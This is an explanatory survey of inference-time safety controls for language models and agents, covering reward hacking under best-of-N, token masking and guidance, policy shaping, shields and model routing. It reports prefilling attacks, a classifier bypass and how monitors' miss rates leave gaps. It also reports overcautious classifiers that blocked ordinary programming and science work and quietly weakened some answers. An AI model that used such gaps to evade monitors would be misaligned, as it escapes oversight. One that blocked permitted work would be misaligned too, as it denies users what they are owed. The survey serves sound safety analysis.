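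In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call this algorithm too conservative in practice, although Block helped design it. It penalises every unusual answer, including unusually good ones. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so the software subtracts the prediction error from the answer's score.

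On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The method was less successful on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems unlike those used to train the small network. Ordinary best-of-N fell there from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, and the penalised version fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better, at 22.1%.

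### Is a well-tuned best-of-N already optimal?

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. This is more favourable to best-of-N than Huang and colleagues' result, but the results don't contradict each other because the two papers measure success and error differently.

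| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against a draw from the reference model |
| Reward model's error | Average squared mistake, ε² | Share of pairs of answers that it ranks wrongly, ε_pw |
| Gap between π* and π_ref | Coverage, C | The part of π* that exceeds M times π_ref, written E_M |
| Tuned best-of-N | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

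The win rate is the chance that the returned answer has a higher true reward than a single answer drawn from the reference model, with a tie counting as half. Sriraman and Block argue that it is the more natural goal because developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers labelled by which is better. This makes the scale of the scores somewhat arbitrary. Doubling every score would change the squared error but not the answer that best-of-N returns.

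When the true reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the two goals are equivalent. Huang and colleagues had already found that tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case, which may explain why pessimism helped so little on mathematics problems. The disagreement is about open-ended answers, some of which are much worse than others.

The win rate has a serious drawback for safety because it doesn't measure how bad a bad answer is. If the pharmacy's assistant recommends a fatal dose, that counts as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsy sentence. An average of true rewards can at least count the fatal dose much more heavily. Sriraman and Block show that a small ε_pw does not guarantee a small shortfall in average reward, so an operator can't derive a limit on serious harm from their theorem.

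Best-of-N remains open to reward hacking even by this measure. Their bound on the shortfall in win rate is, up to a constant,

N × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

and the first term grows with N. The harmful answer with probability 0.001 shows how little error it takes. If the reward model ranks that answer first when it should come last, and ranks everything else correctly, it gets only 0.2% of pairs wrong. Best-of-100 still returns the harmful answer 9.5% of the time.

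Sriraman and Block's simple fix is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top N/M. This has the same form as a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In the same example, with N = 1,000 and M = 10, the software picks from the top 100 answers and returns the harmful one about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. The bound for this method contains M × ε_pw instead of the N × ε_pw in the best-of-N bound, so drawing more answers no longer makes the bound worse. They also construct cases where the pessimistic algorithm has a far lower win rate than this method, whatever its β. The operator still has to choose M without knowing ε_pw, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever people can tune N.

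## How can a model be controlled token by token?

Best-of-N discards whole answers, even when the only mistake came near the start. An operator with access to the logits can intervene sooner by changing the probabilities before each token is drawn. The operator can forbid some tokens, mix in another model's probabilities, or favour tokens that seem likely to lead to a good answer.

### Masking

The pharmacy's assistant might place an order by writing a line of JSON with a product code and a number of packs from 1 to 3. The operator writes these rules down as a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. Before each draw, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

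q(token) = π_ref(token) / m for permitted tokens, and 0 for all others

where m is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Programs such as XGrammar and Outlines do this for any grammar the operator supplies. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains, every finished output then fits the grammar, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the model finishes or whether the content is right.

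Sometimes limiting the form of the output is enough. If no permitted output contains the number 40, an assistant can't order 40 packs. Models often break a system prompt's ban on all tools, but a mask that blocks the opening of a tool call would enforce the ban every time.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the format and correctness of tool calls from four families of models. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote all their calls in a valid format, and enforcing the format changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

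Masking can also make the content worse. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives essentially this example. A model writes five binary digits, with every string equally likely, and the grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each permitted string should then have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so the model picks 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time.

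The mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that an exact method would weight each token by the model's chance of then completing a valid output. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

Problems often start with the required format. A model answering a mathematics question would normally begin with words, so it may give the opening bracket of a JSON object very little probability. The mask forces the bracket, and the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) measure the distortion at each token as log(1/m), where m is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allows. The distortion is 0.1 when m is 0.9 and 4.6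 when m is 0.01, and it adds up over the answer.

Six models with 1 to 14 billion weights were tested on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The largest model solved 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt also described a JSON format, and 47.6% when a mask enforced that format. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points.

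Distorted probabilities probably don't fully explain the masked model's errors. In one example, the format has room only for the final answer, so the model can't write out its working. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, the masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

Reddy and colleagues' remedy helps with both problems. The model first writes a draft without the mask. The software then adds the draft to the input, and the model generates the final answer with the mask on. This raised the largest model's score from 47.6% to 58.6%, but it requires generating two texts instead of one.

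### Mixing in a second model

DExperts, a method from 2021, adjusts a large model's token probabilities using two small models, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable text. A later method, proxy tuning, uses one small model before and after fine-tuning, and adds the difference to the large model's logits:

new logit = large model's logit + (tuned small model's logit − untuned small model's logit)

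In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, the large model might give "take" 60% and "ask" 40%, while tuning moved the small model from 50% for each to 20% for "take" and 80% for "ask". The products are 0.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24 for "take" and 0.4 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64 for "ask", so after rescaling, "ask" rises from 40% to about 73%.

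The operator only has to train the small model, but must run all three models for every token, and the models must share a vocabulary. The method also assumes that a change that suits the small model will suit the large one.

In Nudging, a 2025 method, a small model trained to follow instructions chooses the next token only when the large model is uncertain. The large model counts as uncertain when its most likely token has a probability below some threshold, such as 40%.

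In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested Nudging on large models that had no such training and found that the results depended heavily on the guide and the task. With Qwen3 1.7B as the guide, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 32% to 54% on school mathematics but fell from 58% to 40% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version of Gemma that its developer trained to follow instructions scored 86% on the mathematics.

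Pairs in which the guide chose more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six tests. The guide may perform poorly at the same points as the large model. A bad token from the guide would then leave the large model with low confidence again, so the guide would choose another token.

Frequent intervention seems to be a symptom of a poor match between the models rather than the cause of poor results. When Gan and colleagues rejected all guidance after the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 2 to 9 points in all four model pairs they tested. If too much guidance were the cause, limiting it should have helped. An operator could still use frequent intervention as a warning sign, since measuring it takes only a small sample of answers.

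Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities at the uncertain points:

P(token) = α × P_guide(token) + (1 − α) × P_large(token)

The weight α is mainly the guide's highest token probability divided by the sum of the two models' highest probabilities. If the guide's top token has 60% and the large model's has 30%, α is about two thirds. The software then picks the most likely token in the mixture. The weakness of this method is that a confidently wrong guide gets most of the weight.

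The advertised improvement of up to 50% comes from samples of 100 questions, where one pair of models went from 10% to 15% on a safety test called XSTest. On the full test sets, three pairs improved on Nudging by zero to two points, mostly within the margin of error. The samples also did not predict the full results well. With Nudging, the Qwen and Llama pair scored 3% on the XSTest sample and 52% on the full set.

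### Favouring tokens that lead to good answers

Value guidance uses a prediction of where an answer is heading. The value V of an unfinished answer is the average reward it would get if the model completed it many times. If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, V is the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The software computes V for each candidate token, as if the model had already written it, and draws from

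P(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp(V/β)

where a smaller β means stronger guidance.

Suppose the model gives "take" a probability of 0.7 and "ask" 0.3. "Take" always leads to an unsafe answer (V = 0), and "ask" always leads to a safe one (V = 1). With β = 0.5, the token weights are 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7 and 0.3 × e² = 2.22. Dividing each by their total, 2.92, gives probabilities of about 0.24 for "take" and 0.76 for "ask".

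The formula resembles the tilted distribution that best-of-N approximates, but generating an answer this way doesn't reproduce that distribution exactly. An exact method would weight each token by the average of exp(r/β) over all possible completions, rather than by exp(V/β). If half of the completions have reward 1 and half have reward 0, the exact weight at β = 0.5 is 4.2, whereas exp(V/β) is 2.7. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, note that the exact calculation is impractical because the number of completions grows exponentially with length.

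The idea of guiding text with a second model's judgement is older than chatbots. PPLM (2019) pushed a model towards a chosen topic or tone using the gradients of a classifier, which show how to change the text to raise the classifier's score. FUDGE (2021) trained a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired trait. ARGS (2024) instead used an ordinary reward model to score the text so far plus each candidate token, and added that score to the token's log-probability.

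### Scoring an unfinished answer

ARGS uses a reward model to score unfinished answers, but developers usually train reward models on finished ones. "You can take ibuprofen" might continue with "as often as you like" or with "only if your doctor agrees", and that training doesn't determine what score the first four words should get.

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in this way may give any score to unfinished text. In the extreme case, it scores every answer zero until the last token and then gives the correct score. Such a model would rank finished answers perfectly in best-of-N, but if used to guide generation, it would have no effect until the last token.

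PARGS trains the reward model on unfinished answers as well as finished ones. It cuts a preferred answer and a rejected one to the same length and trains the model to score the preferred answer's fragment higher. Some of these comparisons are misleading, because a good answer and a bad one can start equally well. But with enough data, the scores reflect how often each beginning leads to the preferred answer.

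On summaries written by GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, PARGS got an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.2 for best-of-10. In conversations with Llama 2 7B, PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference that could be chance, while best-of-10 scored 0.17. But best-of-10 generated nine extra answers, while guidance added only about 47% to the computation on Llama.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), scores unfinished text by its best possible completion. This suits a search for the highest reward but is risky for safety, because an opening that leads to harm nine times out of ten would still score high if its best completion were excellent.

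Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate value model in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. The usual method trains the value model to predict the finished answer's reward at every token. With unlimited data from the model it guides, this would give correct predictions, since the best single prediction of a varying reward is its average. In practice, they found that the predictions became almost the same for every token, and so were of little use for choosing between tokens. Hu and colleagues instead required only that the average of the predictions over an answer match its reward.

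In theory, this rule determines the values no better than the old one, because a model could still predict zero until the last token and put the whole reward there. But in practice, when the researchers inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through an answer, the new value model lowered its predictions there much more sharply than the old one.

The new value model also guided generation better. On harmful requests, the unaltered Qwen3 1.7B got an average score of −6.5 from an independent reward model. ARGS raised this to −3.5, the usual value model to 13.0, and the new value model to 16.3. On ordinary requests, the average score was 1.8 for the unaltered model, −9.6 with ARGS, and 5.5 with the new value model.

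### When the predicted value is wrong

The exponential magnifies errors in V. At β = 0.1, overestimating V by 0.3 makes a token's weight about 20 times (e³) too large. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes using V only as a filter. The software removes every token whose V is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so an error in V matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

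If V is exactly right and at least one token always passes, the finished answer is safe with probability at least c. The software doesn't quite meet the second condition because it draws only a limited number of candidates. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest V.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. For example, the unaltered model might answer a request safely 90% of the time, with the threshold set at 0.5. At least half of the answers whose V ever drops below 0.5 must end up unsafe. Only 10% of all answers are unsafe, so at most another 10% can be safe answers that dropped below the threshold, or about 11% of the safe answers. With a threshold of 0.8, the same argument gives a limit of 44%.

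This proof also needs the true V. For a learned V, the operator can adjust the threshold on a held-out set of safe answers, which keeps the rate of interventions on safe answers below a chosen level as long as future requests resemble that set. This guarantee does not limit how many harmful answers get through.

On one set of requests, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 76% to 93.5%. When the researchers added random noise to V, with twice the spread of its predictions, the share was still 87.5%. Exponential guidance reached only 79.5% without noise, but they ran it at a weak setting that could raise one token's weight relative to another's by at most 22%. The same Llama model also supplied the safety labels for training V and judged the final answers, so these results would not reveal any mistakes it made consistently.

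### Intervening only where the model is unsure

Computing V for every candidate at every token takes a lot of computation, and Hu and colleagues found that it is mostly unnecessary. They measure the model's uncertainty by its entropy, the sum of −p × log p over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 1.10 when three are. Guiding only the tokens where entropy was above about 1 usually gave the best results.

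The best share of tokens to guide was between 20% and 80%, depending on the model and task. In most settings, guiding about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. The value model can be smaller than the model it guides. Hu and colleagues used a value model with 4 billion weights to guide models with 8 and 14 billion, and *KARL* (2026) found that a 4-billion-weight value model was enough to choose among a larger search agent's possible next steps.

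The table shows scores out of 10 from GPT-4o, which judged answers to 100 requests of each kind.

| Model and requests | Unaltered base model | Developer's instruction-trained version | Base model guided at every token | Base model guided at uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
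| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Guiding fewer tokens helped slightly on ordinary requests but did slightly worse on harmful ones in two of the three models. Guidance couldn't make up for a weak base model. The Llama model tended to repeat itself and echo the question, and it still performed much worse than the version its developer had trained.

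These results don't necessarily conflict with Gan and colleagues' finding that intervening at more than 20% of tokens goes with worse results. Gan and colleagues compared different pairs of models, and a high rate indicated a bad match. Hu and colleagues changed the rate for the same pair, and their value model only reweighted the large model's ten most likely tokens, which is gentler than replacing a token outright.

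Uncertainty is a sensible signal for when to intervene, partly because harmful requests made the models less certain, especially early in the answer. But the software doesn't intervene when a model is confident about a harmful token, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some confident choices have large effects later.

### Choosing tokens by gradient

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also intervenes where entropy is high, but it can insert tokens that the model would hardly ever generate. The software uses the gradient of the reward model's score to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would change that score. It inserts the most promising token and lets the model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward.

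The main safety test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the harmful opening of the answer and the model continues it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut attack success from 54.0% to 26.2%, while best-of-64 cut it to 34.3%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests with the method than without it (3.6% against 6.0%), though it refused only 0.4% with best-of-64.

On Llama 3.2 3B, attack success fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%. This smaller model also had a weaker reward model, so the experiment can't show whether model size or the reward model limited the drop.

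Much of the reduction in attack success came from the gradients. In a smaller test, attack success was 26% with gradients and 38% when the software drew its candidates from the model in the usual way. Raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 increased attack success by the same amount, from 26% to 38%, and cut the share of inserted tokens from 9.7% to 6.3%.

The gradient method also seemed less prone to reward hacking. On a set of difficult exam questions, best-of-N eventually became less accurate as N grew, while the gradient method became more accurate with each increase in attempts. But the test stopped at eight attempts per stretch of text, so the gradient method's accuracy might still fall with more.

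Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely, but neither kind of guidance keeps this limit. With V between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, exponential guidance can make a single token up to 7.4 times as likely. If V is wrong ten times in a row, a harmful sequence of ten tokens could become almost 500 million times as likely. The gradient method has no limit even for a single token, because it can insert a token that the reference model gives almost no probability.

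## Can an agent be made safer by overriding how it chooses actions?

An agent in a game, or an assistant with a short list of tools, often has only a few possible actions at each step. A classifier can judge each action directly, which is easier than judging an answer from its first few tokens. Mujtaba and colleagues blend the agent's action probabilities with the classifier's, using α as the classifier's weight, and call this test-time policy shaping.

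When the pharmacy's agent gave placing an order 90% and the classifier gave it 20%, an even blend left it at 55%. A more confident classifier would not help much, because

π(action) ≥ (1 − α) × P_agent(action)

At α = 0.8, the order still has a probability of at least 18%, even if the classifier gives it zero. Blending therefore does not rule out any action while α is below 1. In effect, at each step there is a chance, set by α, that the agent chooses as if there were no classifier.

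Multiplying probabilities, as proxy tuning does with tokens, gives a confident classifier much more influence than blending them evenly. If the classifier gave the order a probability of only 0.1%, an even blend would leave it at 45%, while multiplying and rescaling would leave it below 1%.

### From classifiers to action probabilities

Each classifier covers one trait and gives every available action a logit. If the operator wants less of the trait, the software reverses the sign of each logit, then converts the logits into probabilities the same way as for tokens. Suppose the classifier for killing gives "attack" a logit of 2 and "retreat" a logit of −1. Reversing the signs changes these to −2 and 1, so "attack" gets a probability of about 5% and "retreat" about 95%.

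When the operator targets several traits, the software averages their probabilities, so each trait has less influence. If a second classifier gives each of the two actions 50%, the average for "attack" rises to about 27%.

The classifiers' average accuracy of 88.8% is a poor measure of how well they detect harmful actions, because such actions are rare. About 100 examples involved killing and nearly 20,000 did not, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right more than 99% of the time. The classifier for killing caught 94% of the real cases, but its published scores imply about eight false alarms for every correct flag. The scores for the unfair treatment classifier imply more than 70. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms because they only make the agent more cautious, though it can lose points as a result.

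### The MACHIAVELLI games

The test used MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 collection of 134 text adventure games labelled to show which choices involve deception, killing and other wrongs. Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten games that covered these wrongs well and trained a separate agent to score points in each. They trained the classifiers on other games.

The comparison included agents trained with an "artificial conscience", which penalises harmful actions. It also included Llama 2 7B with a prompt telling it to be a good and moral person, and an agent that used the true labels instead of a classifier's guesses.

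The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns show violations on a scale where an agent that chooses at random scores 100. Each blended agent targeted one trait. Points and total violations are averages over all the targets, while the last two columns show the agents that targeted killing and deception.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
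| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Blended, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 104 | 92 |
| Blended, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Blended, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Llama 2 with moral prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method behaves more ethically than both the artificial conscience and the language model, and they highlight the 62-point fall in violations at α = 0.5. But at that setting, the agent lost almost half its points and still committed slightly more violations than Llama 2 with the moral prompt. At α = 1, the classifier alone determines every action, so the agent's training has no effect and the agent scores about the same as random play.

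The fairest comparison with the artificial conscience is at α = 0.2, where total violations were the same. The blended agent scored 19.2 points, and the agent with the conscience scored 27.7. An operator who can retrain should clearly prefer the conscience in these games. Blending suits operators who can't retrain, or who want to change the target trait from day to day.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that most of the fall in total violations came from disrupting the agents' play. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the classifiers to push agents towards violations. For the agents trained for points, total violations still fell, from 162 to 108 at α = 0.2, almost as far as when the classifiers pushed them away from violations. An agent that has learned a long route to a high score probably strays from it once something else makes every fifth choice.

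The classifiers had a large effect on the traits they targeted. At α = 0.8, the killing score was 74 when they pushed against killing and 144 when they pushed towards it. For deception, the scores were 71 and 159. But killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a killing.

Pushing towards violations also undid restraint that agents had learned in training. At α = 0.8, the killing score of the agents with an artificial conscience rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for agents trained only for points. Their deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than for the points-only agents. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, in case earlier training aimed at the wrong values. The result also means that restraint learned in training gives little protection against an operator who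 controls the final choice of action.

Even the agent with the true labels killed 30% as often as a random agent. In some scenes every option is bad, and a better classifier can't help an agent that has already reached one.

### Shields

A shield is a program that avoids such dead ends by looking ahead. It uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state, and blocks the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to attach one. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, an unsafe action has a probability of exactly zero, like a forbidden token under a mask.

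That paper uses a water tank as an example. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is closed, the level falls by 0 or 1 litre a minute. Once the agent opens the valve, it stays open for three minutes, and the level rises by 1 or 2 litres a minute.

The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 4 litres. If the agent opened it at 5 litres, the tank could hold 11 litres after three minutes, and by then the agent could do nothing about it. Looking only one minute ahead would miss this danger, because the tank would hold at most 7 litres at that point. The shield also blocks leaving the valve closed at 1 litre, because the tank could then run dry.

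To find these rules, the software starts with every state that is acceptable in itself. It then repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, until no such states remain. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses a matching definition, in which a state is safe if the agent has some strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the environment does.

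The proof is by induction. The agent starts in a safe state, every safe state permits at least one action, and every permitted action leads to another safe state, so the agent never leaves the safe states. If the tank held only 6 litres, every state would be removed, because opening the valve could always cause an overflow and never opening it could let the tank run dry. No shield would exist, and the operator would learn this before switching anything on.

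The proof holds however the agent was trained and whatever its goals are, so it gives a much stronger guarantee than blending can. But it assumes that the model of the environment is accurate. If the real valve sometimes adds 3 litres a minute, the tank can overflow even if the shield works exactly as designed. Khattar and colleagues' robots had a similar weakness when their simulator was wrong.

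*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by letting the operator supply a range of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. The shield must always leave the agent a permitted choice, whichever probabilities in that range are the true ones. The guarantee therefore holds under some uncertainty about the environment, but it does not apply if the true probabilities fall outside the range.

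Building a shield has also become easier in simple environments. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a small grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the agent a yes-or-no mask. In one of its games, an opponent chases the agent, and the shield is designed for an opponent that plays as well as possible. The agent can then focus on its task instead of learning to avoid capture by trial and error.

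A grid world's code defines everything that can happen in it. Nobody has a comparable model of the internet, or of what a customer will do with advice, so a shield can't enforce a rule such as "do no harm" on a general assistant.

A shield could still enforce narrower rules. A mask on the pharmacy's order form can limit each order to three packs, but the assistant could place ten such orders. A shield that counts the packs each customer has ordered that day could block any order that would take the total past three. Its model of the environment would be just that count, which changes only when an order goes through. The shield could not determine whether three packs are safe for a particular customer.

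### Handing the conversation to another model

Some chatbot services replace the whole policy instead of adjusting it. If a classifier flags something in the conversation, a different model writes the reply.

OpenAI was testing such a router in ChatGPT in September 2025. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It decided separately for each message. In October, OpenAI said that it sent messages showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, but that it would change this to send many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant for faster replies.

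Anthropic built routing into Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5, the model from the AISI hacking exercise, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed. This arrangement was still in place in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

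The two companies expect the replacement model to be safer for different reasons. OpenAI chose models that it thought would handle distress with more care, while Anthropic chose a less capable one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

The risk of the whole service depends on both models. If the classifier misses a share m of dangerous requests, and the main and replacement models answer such requests harmfully at rates h₁ and h₂, the service answers them harmfully at a rate of

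m × h₁ + (1 − m) × h₂

Suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, and the main model gives harmful answers to 80% of the requests it receives while the replacement does so for 10%. Then 13.5% of harmful requests get harmful answers, and 9.5 of those percentage points come from the replacement. Even with a perfect classifier, the rate would be 10%.

The replacement may well be the weak point in practice. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) reads Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5.1 as showing that every successful attack in the company's tests ran on the replacement model. That result is reassuring about the classifiers and the strongest model, but testing the classifiers alone would have missed these attacks.

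Some of Fable 5's launch tests had this limitation. Anthropic found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. But in those runs, the software blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers.

### How often the router is wrong

In a harder test, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The researchers found none in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

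Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards and get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it can't be used as m for attacks in general. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

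The closest published figures to a general miss rate come from a related system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Fable 5 judges each conversation right after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The system monitors misuse and doesn't choose which model replies. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

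When harmful conversations are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the system catches 78% of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 999, or about 13 false alarms for every correct flag.

Checking requests twice can reduce false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how this works in Claude Opus 5. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's activations on every request, and a second model checks only the requests the probe flags. Any dangerous request the probe misses therefore gets no second check. If the probe catches 98% of dangerous requests and the second model recognises 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. The checks also cover files, search results and connected tools, so a document can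 trigger the switch even if the user's question is harmless.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. At launch, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but far more often in some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

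According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Many of those switches had evidently been unnecessary, including some triggered by questions about lab results and symptoms. Safeguards still lowered performance in September. Paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards acted on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

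OpenAI had similar trouble with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It warned that its monitors might affect legitimate developers while it was adjusting the system. A user complained of false cybersecurity flags in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, and quoted an OpenAI plan to notify people when it rerouted them.

### What the user sees

A user who doesn't know that the model was switched can't judge the answer properly or report a mistake. The Decoder reported in 2025 that ChatGPT did not notify users when it moved them to a stricter model, although it would name the model if asked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI told users when a request needed extra safety checks and let them retry with a faster, less capable model.

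Anthropic notified users of some limits on Fable 5, but Fortune (2026) reports that on some requests the system made the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't.

### Safe policies that become unsafe together

Routing guarantees that a single reply is no more likely to cause harm than one from the riskier of the two models, given the same conversation so far. This holds however bad the classifier is, because one of the two models always writes the reply. Blending action probabilities gives the same guarantee at each step, and some ways of combining several models' answers have stronger proven guarantees.

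The guarantee doesn't cover a whole sequence of actions. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent unlocks a medicine cabinet and then walks away. One policy always unlocks the cabinet and stays beside it, while another always leaves it locked and walks away. Neither causes harm. But if the software blends them evenly at each step, the agent has a 50% chance of unlocking the cabinet and then a 50% chance of walking away, so it leaves the medicines unguarded in a quarter of runs.

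## Which safety guarantees can be proved, and what do they assume?

A shield that keeps a running total of packs can stop several small orders from adding up to a dangerous one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. Its method, InferenceGuard, sets a limit on the total harm in each answer and tracks how much of that limit remains as the answer grows.

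### A harm budget for each answer

A cost function, in practice another model, gives each new token a harm score of zero or more. Apart from a small discount on later tokens, the budget changes like this:

budget left after a token = budget left before it − cost of the token

The policy can take the remaining budget into account when it chooses the next token, so it can be more careful when little is left. While any budget remains, the policy is penalised only for being unhelpful, but once the budget runs out, the penalty is infinite.

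Ji and colleagues prove that if a policy has the lowest possible average penalty, and that average is finite, it stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". The penalty for going over budget is infinite, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would make the average infinite, contradicting the assumption that it is finite.

A finite average is easy to achieve, because it only takes one answer that fits the budget, such as a polite refusal. The policy in the theorem can choose any tokens, so the best policy writes the most helpful answer that fits. The theorem assumes that someone can find this answer, which is the main difficulty.

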